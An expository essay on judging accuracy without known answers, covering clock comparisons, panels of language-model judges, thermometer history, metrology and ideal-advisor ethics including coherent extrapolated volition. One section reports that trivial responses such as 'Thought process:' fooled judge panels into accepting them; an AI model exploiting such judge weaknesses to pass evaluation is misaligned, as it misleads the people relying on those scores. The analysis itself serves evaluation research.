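The formula can also give a clock a negative variance, which is impossible but happens easily when there is little data. Suppose that in a single comparison, A is 1 unit ahead of B, and C is 2 units ahead of A. The squared differences are 1, 4 and 9, so the formula gives A a variance of (1 + 4 − 9) ÷ 2 = −2. With a single comparison, the clock in the middle always gets a negative variance. But a negative estimate from a lot of data is evidence that the errors are not independent.

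In *KLTS*, Lantz, Calosso and colleagues (2019) developed a way to handle small amounts of data. Their program draws ten million sets of three possible variances at random and weights each set by how probable it makes the observed differences. This gives a range of plausible values for each clock, none of them negative. In simulations, the ranges were reliable even when the data amounted to a single independent observation. But the calculation still assumes that the clocks are independent, so it accounts for the uncertainty from having few readings but not for shared errors.

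### Judges who answer yes or no

The same reasoning works for people or models that sort things into categories. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) cites a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene as early work on this problem. Dawid and Skene estimated how accurately doctors made diagnoses from medical charts without knowing the correct diagnoses.

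Suppose three judges each decide whether many medical summaries are acceptable. Judges 1, 2 and 3 are right with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, whether or not the summary is acceptable. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the truth, so among the acceptable summaries, judge 1 is equally likely to be wrong whether judge 2 is right or wrong, and likewise among the unacceptable ones.

Two judges agree if they are both right or both wrong, which has probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Let c₁₂ be twice this agreement rate minus 1, so that it is 1 for judges who always agree and 0 for judges who agree half the time. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

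c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ removes judges 2 and 3:

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ ÷ c₂₃

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of the summaries, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent, the three values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For judge 1, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, so p₁ is 0.9. The same calculation gives p₂ = 0.8 and p₃ = 0.7.

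However, −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce the same agreement rates, because three judges who reversed all their verdicts would agree with one another just as often. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues point out that someone outside the panel has to decide which solution is correct. People usually do this by assuming that most judges do better than chance.

They can also check an *anchor*, a case whose correct verdict they know independently. Suppose all three judges agree about a summary, and an editor who reads it carefully finds that they are right. All three judges are right about 50.4 per cent of summaries if their accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but only 0.6 per cent if their accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This check therefore favours the first solution by 84 to 1.

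Dawid and Skene's method is more general than this formula because it allows a judge to make one kind of mistake more often than another. It starts with a guess at the correct answers, uses them to estimate each judge's error rates, uses those rates to improve the answers, and repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing. It still assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the correct answers.

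One anchor is enough to choose between two solutions, but not to show that either is right. Suppose the three judges are really detecting whether a summary looks thorough, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. They will agree exactly as often as before. But if looking thorough and being acceptable go together in only 60 per cent of cases, judge 1 is right about acceptability only 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 per cent of the time, and the other two are right 56 and 54 per cent of the time. The formula has correctly measured how well the judges detect whether a summary looks thorough, rather than whether it is acceptable.

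### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models often learn from similar data, so when developers use several of them as judges, the judges may share errors. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They gave four language models the records of 47 failed attempts by an AI agent to fix a software problem, mixed with ten successful ones, and asked for the step at which the agent made its first mistake.

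They also measured where each failed attempt went wrong without relying on anyone's opinion. They restarted the agent many times from different points in the attempt and recorded how often it succeeded. The decisive step was the one where its chance of success fell the most.

Two of the judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, gave the same answer for 52 of the 57 records, but each named the decisive step in only three of the 47 failed attempts. They therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 39 of those attempts. They also both reported mistakes in eight of the ten successful attempts. The other two judges, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3, matched each other on only 21 records and were no better at finding the decisive step. Together, the four judges named 162 steps, seven of which were decisive.

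Some of the other 155 answers may still be right, because the judges had to find the first mistake, and an agent can make a real mistake that barely affects its chance of success. But for 66 per cent of the steps the judges named, Shen and colleagues measured no fall in that chance. Anyone who took agreement between the two GPT-6 models as evidence that they had found the cause of a failure would usually have been wrong.

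Near-duplicates like these also distort estimates of accuracy. Suppose judges 1 and 2 always give the same verdict, judge 3 is independent of them, and all three are right 70 per cent of the time. Judge 3 will agree with each of the others 58 per cent of the time. The formula then gives judges 1 and 2 an accuracy of 100 per cent and judge 3 only 58 per cent. The independent judge looks worst, like the clock in a different room, because it doesn't share the others' errors.

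A majority vote does not protect against mistakes that most of the panel make. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) showed a panel of small language models the correct answer to a question and asked whether another response was also correct. When the response was only the words "Thought process:", the majority accepted it in 67 per cent of cases. When it was the single word "Solution", they accepted it in 56 per cent.

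### Separating quality from shared biases

Zhao and colleagues designed a method, also called CARE, to estimate shared errors and remove them. It treats the judges' scores as the result of several hidden factors. One is the quality of the output. The others are *confounders*, such as length or style, which influence many judges at once but aren't part of quality.

CARE takes the scores that all the judges gave to a large number of outputs and calculates how strongly each pair of judges is related when the scores of all the other judges are held fixed. Two judges may still be related because of something specific to them, such as one being a modified version of the other, or because both respond to a hidden factor.

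In the table of relations between judges, a direct connection between two judges affects only their own entry, whereas a hidden factor produces a regular pattern across much of the table. CARE therefore looks for two tables whose difference is as close as possible to the original. The first represents the direct connections and must be mostly zeros. The second represents the hidden factors and must have a pattern that a small number of factors could produce.

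The next step is to separate the factors, which is difficult because different sets of factors can produce the same pattern. Suppose the scores depend on quality and length, which vary independently and by equal amounts. Then "quality plus length" and "quality minus length" are also uncorrelated, and any score that combines quality and length can be rewritten as a combination of these two. The relations between pairs of judges fit both descriptions equally well. A quantity is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, so the two factors here are not identifiable without further assumptions.

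CARE has two versions, which make different assumptions. CARE-SVD assumes that the factors differ in strength and that their patterns of influence on the judges are orthogonal (at right angles to one another). In the simplest case, each judge responds to only one factor. The orthogonality assumption is doubtful for language models, since the same judge may well respond to both quality and length. Zhao and colleagues add a correction for overlapping patterns, which helped in a simulation where the patterns overlapped but made the estimates slightly worse where they did not.

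CARE-Tensor uses the table of direct connections to sort the judges into three groups with no direct connections between them. For each output, it multiplies three scores, one from each group, and then averages the products over all the outputs. These averages contain information that pairs of judges do not provide. In the basic version, each output is good or bad, and has or lacks the confounding feature. If the three groups' scores are independent within each of these four combinations, and some technical conditions also hold, the averages determine how common each combination is and what score each judge typically gives it.

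At this stage CARE has several unnamed factors. By default, it treats the factor that accounts for most of the shared variation in the scores as quality, and weights the judges' scores accordingly. If most of the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, this choice may be wrong, and CARE will estimate length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives when the default is doubtful. Developers can prefer a factor that influences all the competent judges to a similar degree, or they can get people to rate a few outputs and choose the factor that best matches those ratings. The human ratings provide information from outside the panel, but they do not help if the raters also favour length.

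Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public benchmarks with panels of 11 to 20 language models, and compared its results with human ratings or labels. On all six benchmarks with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the smallest average error, between 3 and 25 per cent lower than that of the best alternative. They report an improvement of up to 26.8 per cent over majority voting, but that figure comes from a benchmark where majority voting did much worse than a simple average of the judges' scores. CARE improved on that average by only 9 per cent.

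On the other six benchmarks, the judges chose between two categories or two responses. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method matched the human labels.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-Better | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
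| PKU-Safer | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat majority voting on all six benchmarks, but CARE-SVD and the Dawid-Skene method each did worse on three of them. Estimating the judges' errors can therefore give worse results than ignoring them if the assumptions behind the estimates are wrong. A developer with only the judges' scores could not have found out which methods did worse than majority voting, because the comparison in the table depends on the human labels.

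Another experiment tested whether superficial changes affected the combined scores. Adding emojis and decorative formatting to a response changed the majority score by an average of 0.92 on a scale from 1 to 10, but CARE's score by only 0.38. That is a useful improvement, but a method that gave every response the same score would not have been affected. CARE also reduced the panel's acceptance of "Thought process:" as a correct answer from 67 per cent of cases to zero, though the panel still accepted "Solution" in 37 per cent.

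### An alarm that needs no correct answers

We can learn something from disagreement without assuming that errors are independent. If two judges give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this fact in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* to build an alarm that goes off only when at least one judge must have failed to meet a chosen standard.

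His example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two chatbots' answers to the same question. A judge can choose the first answer (a), choose the second (b), or call a tie. The two judges are GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators. The alarm needs only the number of times each judge gave each verdict.

| Judge | a | b | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators of MT-Bench | 5 | 10 | 10 |
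| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose a good judge must recognise more than two-thirds of the cases where a is better, more than two-thirds of the cases where b is better, and more than two-thirds of the ties. GPT-4 chose a only four times, so it can meet this standard only if a is correct at most five times. The creators chose b ten times, so they can meet it only if b is correct at most 14 times. GPT-4 called three ties, so it also needs there to be at most four ties. If both judges met the standard, there could be at most 23 comparisons, but there are 25, so at least one judge has failed.

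A program can go through all 351 possible divisions of the 25 comparisons between a, b and ties, and check whether both judges could have met the standard under each one. The alarm goes off if they could not have met it under any division.

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these figures set off the alarm even when the standard is 50 per cent. A companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), puts the threshold at about 46 per cent. The figures support neither claim. If a is correct six times, b is correct 15 times and there are four ties, both judges can be right on at least two-thirds of the cases in every category, even when we match up their answers to each question. The alarm should therefore go off only for standards above two-thirds.

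The alarm doesn't show which judge failed. If the correct answers are five a's, ten b's and ten ties, the creators may have made no mistakes, while GPT-4 must have missed at least seven of the ties. But if the correct answers are four a's, 18 b's and three ties, GPT-4 may have been perfect, and the creators must have missed at least eight of the b's. Some of the questions may also have no correct answer. The human experts in MT-Bench agreed with one another only about 80 per cent of the time.

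In this example, both judges did badly when Corrada-Emmanuel compared them with a majority of the human experts. The creators matched the majority on 14 of the 25 comparisons and GPT-4 on 15. GPT-4 recognised only one of the seven ties. An alarm set just above two-thirds would have been correct, but it could have proved only that at least one judge had failed.

Comparing the judges' answers question by question gives another bound. The two judges disagreed on nine of the 25 comparisons, so they made at least nine mistakes between them. One of them must have made at least five, and so was right at most 80 per cent of the time. This comparison can also reveal disagreements that don't show up in the totals, since two judges could each choose a ten times, b ten times and a tie five times without ever giving the same answer to a question.

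If both judges give the same answer to every question, the alarm never goes off, whatever the standard, because their answers could all be correct, though they could also all be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the alarm to a smoke alarm, which can show that something is wrong without identifying the cause. Unlike a smoke alarm, it stays silent in the most serious case, where every judge makes the same mistake.

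### What agreement, overlap and audits can establish

In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) prove a more general result about agreement for a panel of AI systems whose verdicts depend on the truth only through some shared representation of each item. In the earlier example, the shared representation was whether a summary looked thorough. Once we know that, learning whether the summary is acceptable doesn't help us further predict the judges' verdicts.

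Their theorem has two parts. The first limits how accurate the panel can be. If looking thorough matches being acceptable in only 60 per cent of cases, in the way described earlier, no method of combining the verdicts can be right more than 60 per cent of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this limit.

When judges rely on a shared representation, people can't work out the panel's accuracy from the verdicts alone. How often the judges agree depends on how they respond to the representation, not on how it relates to the truth. For the three judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the majority verdict matches whether a summary looks thorough 90.2 per cent of the time. The majority is therefore right 90.2 per cent of the time if thorough-looking summaries are always acceptable and the others never are, but only 9.8 per cent of the time if the reverse is true. The verdicts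 would have the same pattern in both cases, and every accuracy in between is also possible. If the shared representation completely determines the panel's verdict, the panel's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

The theorem applies very widely, because the shared representation can be the whole text that the judges read. It does not imply that an accuracy of 9.8 per cent is as likely as one of 90.2 per cent. People often have other reasons to trust a panel, such as its record on questions with known answers, but those reasons cannot come from agreement among the judges. Dawid and Skene's method avoids the theorem only by assuming that what all the judges respond to is the truth, and Chang and Zhang note that no one can test this assumption using the judges' verdicts.

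They then ask what people can learn when an expert checks some of the results. In their invented example, three AI reviewers read 1,000 papers submitted to a conference and nominate 200 of them. Human experts read only those 200 and accept 120. The aim is to find the papers the experts would accept, so any bias the experts share is part of the standard. The acceptance rate shows that 60 per cent of the nominations were good, but not how many acceptable papers the AI reviewers missed.

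The reviewers' *recall* is the share of acceptable papers that they found. It is 100 per cent if none of the other 800 papers is acceptable, and 120 ÷ 920, or 13 per cent, if all of them are. Without further information, it could be anywhere between these two values.

A record of which reviewer nominated which paper can narrow this range. Suppose each reviewer nominated 30 accepted papers that no one else did, each pair nominated six that the third did not, and all three nominated 12. Of the acceptable papers that reviewer 3 missed, reviewer 2 found 36, and reviewer 1 found six of those 36, or one in six. If reviewer 1 was equally likely to find the papers that both other reviewers missed, the 30 papers that only reviewer 1 found are one-sixth of that group. The group would then contain 180 papers, 150 of which all three reviewers missed.

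Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them appear in a second. The calculation gives an exact number only if the reviewers find papers independently. But Chang and Zhang need only a weaker assumption, that a paper found by one reviewer is at least as likely as other acceptable papers to be found by another. This is plausible if some good papers are easier to recognise than others. Reviewer 1 would then find at most one in six of the papers that reviewer 2 missed, and the number they both missed would be at least 150. Recall is therefore at most 120 ÷ 270, or 44 per cent, which narrows the range from 13–100 per cent to 13–44 per cent.

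This upper limit still holds if AI systems tend to miss the same papers, although that tendency would ruin an estimate that assumes independent errors. The limit can be wrong when reviewers have different specialities. If one recognises only good theoretical papers and another only good experimental ones, their nominations will hardly overlap, even if together they have found nearly everything. Chang and Zhang recommend applying the calculation within each speciality in such cases. The lower limit stays at 13 per cent because there may be many acceptable papers that none of these reviewers can recognise, and this cannot be ruled out from the papers they did find.

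An organiser might add a fourth reviewer. If the new reviewer is interchangeable with the other three, they will find on average at most 30 new papers, the number each existing reviewer found alone. That would leave at least 120 acceptable papers undiscovered, if the calculation above is right. A reviewer of a different kind might find more, but we can't tell how many from the first three reviewers' nominations.

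The only way to estimate the number of missed papers without making assumptions about the reviewers is to read some of the papers they rejected. Chang and Zhang calculate that the experts would need to read 192 of the other 800, chosen at random, to estimate the number to within 50 with 95 per cent confidence. The required sample would be the same whether three reviewers or three hundred had nominated the first 200 papers.

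Suppose the experts find that 40 of the 192 papers are acceptable. This suggests that the reviewers missed about 167 papers and that recall is about 42 per cent, with a plausible range from 36 to 51 per cent. If the experts find only 15 acceptable papers, the estimate falls to about 63 missed papers, with a plausible maximum of about 113. That maximum is below the minimum of 150 from the overlap calculation, so the organiser would have good evidence that the assumption about overlap was wrong. The audit takes almost as much expert time as reading the original 200 nominations, whereas with a fourth reviewer the experts would read only that reviewer's new nominations.

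## Correcting a standard in stages

Experts can audit a pile of rejected papers because they recognise an acceptable paper when they read one, but the first makers of thermometers had nobody who could recognise a temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman graduated his thermometers by a standard of his own. Less than two centuries later, physicists were correcting thermometers by hundredths of a degree, although nobody had found a perfect thermometer. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang explains how they did it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's lecture slides on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, collect much of his evidence.

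### The circle in testing a thermometer

Thermometer makers could agree on the two ends of a scale by using events that seemed always to happen at the same temperature. They marked 0 where ice melts and 100 where water boils, and divided the space between into equal parts. But thermometers with different liquids gave different readings everywhere between those two points, as NYU's slides show.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
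|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Equal divisions give true temperatures only if the liquid expands evenly as the temperature rises. To test whether mercury does, someone would have to warm it by equal steps of temperature and measure how much it expands at each step, but they would need a thermometer to know that the steps were equal. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement*. People use a law to infer a quantity they cannot observe from one they can, but they cannot test the law without already having values for the unobservable quantity.

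According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach held that no fact settles which liquid expands most evenly, because "equal steps of temperature" means nothing until people choose a standard liquid. On that view, a mercury thermometer could be wrong only if people had chosen a different standard.

A century earlier, Jean-André De Luc had tried to find the true temperature by mixing hot and cold water. He reasoned that equal amounts of water from the two ends of his 80-degree scale should mix to a temperature halfway between them, at 40 degrees. In that mixture, a thermometer filled with mercury read 38.6, one with olive oil 37.8, one with alcohol 33.7 and one with water 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given people mercury for making thermometers.

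De Luc's argument assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. John Dalton thought it did not, and that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, who had a different theory of heat, thought they were colder. De Luc had replaced an untested assumption about mercury with one about water, and nobody could test that without a thermometer either.

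### Thermometers that agree with their own kind

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tried a more modest test, checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. If temperature is a real property, an object has only one temperature at a time, so two thermometers that give different readings for it cannot both be right. Chang calls this the *principle of single value*, and thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify it. But it is a much weaker assumption than De Luc's, since it includes no claim about how heat behaves.

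Mercury failed the test because thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings above 100. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal showed 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass showed 354. Air did much better. Regnault filled two thermometers with air at different densities and compared them up to about 340 degrees, and their readings never differed by more than 0.29 of a degree. This agreement did not hold for gases in general, since a thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320 degrees.

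Such a test proves more when the instruments differ more. A hundred identical water thermometers would agree perfectly, yet all of them would fall as the temperature rose from 0 to 4 degrees, because water shrinks as it warms over that range. Regnault's result was informative because he changed the density of the air, which could easily have changed the readings.

Regnault's apparatus also contained a mercury thermometer, the type he had discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang argues that this was acceptable because the tubes held so little air that a bad reading there hardly affected the result, and because Regnault was checking whether the final readings agreed, however he had obtained them.

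Regnault established, without knowing any true temperature, that the type of glass was causing errors of several degrees in mercury thermometers. He did not prove that air expands evenly, because all air thermometers could share the same distortion. He was also lucky that his test gave a clear result, since several types of thermometer might have passed while disagreeing with each other, or none might have passed.

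### Correcting air with a theory of engines

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. He found one in the theory of heat engines. An engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. Sadi Carnot had described a perfectly reversible engine, with no friction and no leaks of heat. In 1854 Thomson defined the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies, T₁ and T₂, by the heat that such an engine takes in and releases, Q₁ and Q₂:

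T₁ ÷ T₂ = Q₁ ÷ Q₂

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and releases 300, the hot body has four-thirds the absolute temperature of the cold one. This relationship describes the target temperature scale exactly once people have chosen the size of a degree, but nobody can build the engine.

The theory also implied that a thermometer containing an ideal gas would show absolute temperature exactly. No real gas is ideal, but people can measure how far a gas departs from the ideal. Thomson and James Joule forced gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature it went in, while a real gas should come out slightly cooler. They used their measurements to work out how far an air thermometer differs from the absolute scale. According to NYU's slides, their corrections are about 0.04 of a degree or less between 0 and 100 degrees, and about 0.41 at 300.

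This looks circular again, since the calculation needs temperatures and the only available temperatures came from the thermometers under correction. Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier dealt with this in 1887 by making the correction repeatable. They wrote the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant, T the absolute temperature and φ the gas's small departure from the ideal. Joule and Thomson's results put φ for air at about 0.0012 at the melting point of ice and normal pressure, and made it fall with the cube of T. To calculate φ, a physicist needs T. She can put in the air thermometer's reading instead, use the resulting φ to correct the reading, and then calculate φ again from the corrected reading.

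The formula shows why this works. Suppose she starts with a reading near the melting point that is 1 degree too high. Her value for φ will then be about 1 per cent too small, which changes the corrected temperature by only about 0.0035 of a degree. Each round divides the error by nearly 300, so the process settles almost at once on the same answer from any sensible starting point. That answer is the absolute temperature only if the formula for φ is right. Chang also thinks Joule and Thomson should not have stopped at a single correction, however small. Someone had to show that the corrections keep shrinking for each gas, and that all the gases end up on the same scale.

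### Chang's account of progress

Chang calls this pattern *epistemic iteration*. People begin with an imperfect standard, use it to build another, and then use the second to correct the first. To judge temperature, they at first had only their sense of touch. Elgin, in *Iterative Explication*, describes how investigators set aside disputed cases and kept those in which nearly everyone agreed that one thing was hotter than another. They accepted an early device if its liquid rose and fell correctly in most of the agreed cases, and then used it to settle some of the disputes. For example, a lake feels chilly to someone who has just dived in and mild a few minutes later. People had first accepted the device because it matched their sensations, but they could now use it to find that the lake had not warmed up.

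A standard can therefore be used to find its own faults. Chang can see the scratches on his glasses by looking at them while he wears them. Similarly, Regnault found faults in mercury thermometers by comparing them with each other, and the readings of air thermometers were used to calculate the corrections to those same thermometers.

According to NYU's slides, Chang thinks progress cannot mean getting closer to the truth if people are to assess it, because nobody can compare a theory with the truth. They have to judge progress by qualities they can recognise, such as consistency, precision and the range of things a theory explains. He goes further about absolute temperature, claiming that it had no real values for thermometers to approach until people succeeded in connecting its abstract definition to real instruments.

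Realists reject the bolder claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that if quantities had no values apart from the ways people measure them, it would be hard to explain what scientists mean by an error, why newer methods tend to improve on older ones, or why very different instruments often give similar results. A defender of Chang can accept that something in a cup of tea makes both mercury and alcohol rise, and still deny that it had an exact numerical value before anyone had defined the scale. The realist arguments support the claim that thermometers respond to something real better than they support the claim that it had a precise value in degrees all along.

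### Accuracy when nobody knows the true value

The official definition of accuracy supports the realists' view. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains an international vocabulary for the science of measurement. Its entry *measurement accuracy* defines accuracy as closeness of agreement between a measured value and a true value of the quantity someone intends to measure. A note adds that accuracy is not a quantity and has no numerical value. One measurement is more accurate than another if its error is smaller.

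Experimenters cannot compare a result with the true value, because finding that value was the point of the experiment. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls this the *problem of unknowability* and illustrates it with the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Physicists have published recommended values for the constant for decades, each with a margin of uncertainty. From 1941 onwards, the values get closer together and the margins shrink, so the series seems to converge. But several times, as between 1950 and 1952, the new value was so far from the old one that their margins did not overlap.

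In 1984 the international vocabulary defined uncertainty as an estimate of the range in which the true value lies. Some of the published ranges don't overlap, so they can't all contain the true value, and the latest one may be wrong too. Some misses are expected, because the ranges express probabilities. Grégis thinks the jumps between published values are too large and too frequent for this to explain them, though he does not do the statistical analysis that would prove it.

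In *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (2011), Eran Tal argues that people evaluate the accuracy of a standard by comparing its physical versions with each other, using a model of each one, rather than with an unknown value. The definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. Each laboratory builds a clock, calculates how magnetic fields, heat and motion affect its atoms, corrects for those effects and states how uncertain the corrections are. Suppose that two clocks have independent uncertainties of 3 and 4 units. The uncertainty of the difference between them is then √(3² + 4²), or 5 units. If the clocks differ by 4 units, the difference is consistent with both models. If they differ by 20, at least one laboratory has probably missed something.

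According to Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, such tests show that choosing a standard is more than a matter of convenience, because the instruments may disagree. Tal says Mach's followers overlooked this. But laboratories can also produce agreement by stating larger uncertainties. Grégis describes a long dispute among physicists about how large these should be. Some wanted margins wide enough to be safe, while others preferred narrower ones because a wide margin, though seldom wrong, hides disagreements that would lead someone to look for a fault.

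Grégis takes no side on whether true values exist. He proposes thinking of accuracy as something scientists achieve gradually by finding and correcting errors. An earlier paper, *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications* (de Courtenay and Grégis, 2017), defends the idea of a true value as a guide to that work. Scientists can detect an error that affects every reading from one apparatus only when a different apparatus gives a different result. They have a reason to treat the difference as an error and look for its cause only if they think there is one right answer.

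In practice, Tal and Grégis would have laboratories do much the same things, but their accounts differ on errors that all the laboratories share. If every laboratory's model left out the same effect, the clocks would pass every test Tal describes and still be inaccurate by the official definition. The official definition therefore better explains what would have gone wrong, although Tal's is better at explaining what evidence anyone can have that no such error has occurred.

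Teller, in *Measurement Accuracy Realism*, attacks the assumption that a single number is the true temperature of a glass of water. One reason to doubt it is that the water near the surface is usually a little cooler than the water in the middle, so "the temperature of the water" does not pick out a value to the millionth of a degree. But a thermometer that reads 10 degrees too high is still wrong under every reasonable way of making that phrase precise.

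In 2019, physicists redefined the kilogram in the international system of units by giving the Planck constant an exact value. That value is now exact by definition, so any remaining errors are in the kilogram masses people make. Physicists had measured this hidden quantity for decades before they decided to make it a standard.

### Advisers who know everything

Some philosophers define what is good or right as Thomson defined temperature, by a perfect process that nobody can carry out. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth analysed moral judgements as claims about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, favours nobody, feels no passion about the case and is consistent.

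In the 1980s, Peter Railton gave a similar account of what is good for an individual. It is what that person would want himself to want in his actual situation if he were fully informed and reasoned without mistakes. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

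These descriptions specify who judges and under what conditions, but not what the judge would decide. People can still take some steps toward those conditions. If a doctor prefers a summary that wrongly lists 400 patients in a trial, an editor can tell her that there were only 40 and ask again. Her second answer is a better guide to what she would say with full information, at least if nothing else she has yet to learn would reverse it.

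David Sobel argued in 1994 that the last step may be impossible. To compare two lives properly, an adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But part of what it is like to live in an Amish community may be never having known the alternatives, and an adviser who remembers a hundred other lives cannot experience that. If he experiences the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how he experiences the later ones. If he forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, those memories may not let him compare the lives fairly. Sobel also worried that such an adviser might see an ordinary human life as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that his actual self would be better off dead.

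Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that how information strikes people depends on their character, so there may be no single point of view from which one person could appreciate all of it. She also asked why the adviser's wishes should count for the person he advises. Lonnie would happily take advice from someone just like him who knows about dehydration, but it is much less clear that he should obey someone whom total knowledge has changed beyond recognition.

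Railton's theory already contains part of a reply, because the adviser says what he wants for the actual Lonnie, not what he would enjoy himself. That does not help if the adviser despises Lonnie's life. Rosati later suggested also requiring that the person would accept the authority of the improvements when thinking clearly in ordinary circumstances. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested replacing the single adviser with many, each familiar with different lives, who would negotiate like members of a parliament.

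A parliament needs voting rules, and different rules may produce different advice, so anyone who gives this reply must give up the claim that the description picks out one target. This matters little for Lonnie, since every version of the adviser would keep him away from the milk, but it matters a great deal for someone choosing between two careers, because the advisers might never agree.

### Reflective equilibrium

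In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls described a method in which a person starts with her firmest current judgements about particular cases and looks for general principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she gives up whichever she is less sure of, and continues until her principles and judgements all fit together. Rawls called this state *reflective equilibrium*.

An editor might believe that a good summary includes everything a doctor could need, and also that a particular half-page summary is excellent. If she then notices that the summary omits the drug's price, she can resolve the contradiction by deciding either that the summary is not excellent or that completeness matters less than she thought.

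The more ambitious form of the method requires a person to consider every plausible alternative conception and the arguments for each. Rawls doubted that anyone could get that far, and he left open whether there is only one such equilibrium. He thought people could still study the conceptions they know about. The method gives them steps they can carry out and a condition they can partly check. But many sets of opinions can meet the condition, and some are plainly wrong. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that people who think a coin is "due" to land tails after a run of heads might also accept the general principle behind this belief. Their judgements and their principle would then be in equilibrium, even though both are wrong.

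### Coherent extrapolated volition and indirect normativity

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied ideal reflection to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, rather than on their present wishes. Where these extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI should not intervene.

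Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Correcting that one false belief shows that Fred should get box B. Yudkowsky recognised that longer extrapolations are less reliable, and he named three signs of trouble. *Spread* is uncertainty about what a person would come to want, *muddle* is contradiction within those wishes, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he is now. He also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to block an action than to authorise one.

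The proposal fixes some directions of improvement and a rule for acting on the results, but not the order in which people learn things, how long the process lasts, or how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky leaves such choices partly to the extrapolation itself, which should go as people would wish it to go. This is circular in the same way as the thermometer correction. In the gas calculation, a physicist can show that the correction makes an error in the starting temperature nearly 300 times smaller. Nobody has a comparable figure for an error in the first guess about how to improve people's wishes.

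Paul Christiano tried to make such a definition mathematically precise in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012). *Indirect normativity* means specifying values through a process that would discover them, instead of listing them. He starts with a large body of data about one person's brain and defines a model of that person using the simple programs that reproduce the data. He then defines an imaginary environment in which the modelled person can think for as long as necessary, with enormous computing power and help from copies of themselves and simulated colleagues. At the end, the person writes down a rule that assigns a value to every outcome. An AI would try to maximize the value that rule assigns.

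The AI would reason about the result of this process without anyone having to run it, as a mathematician can reason about a number too large to write out. It might be confident that the person would not reward the destruction of humanity even if it never worked out the whole rule, because that judgement holds for all, or nearly all, of the admissible targets.

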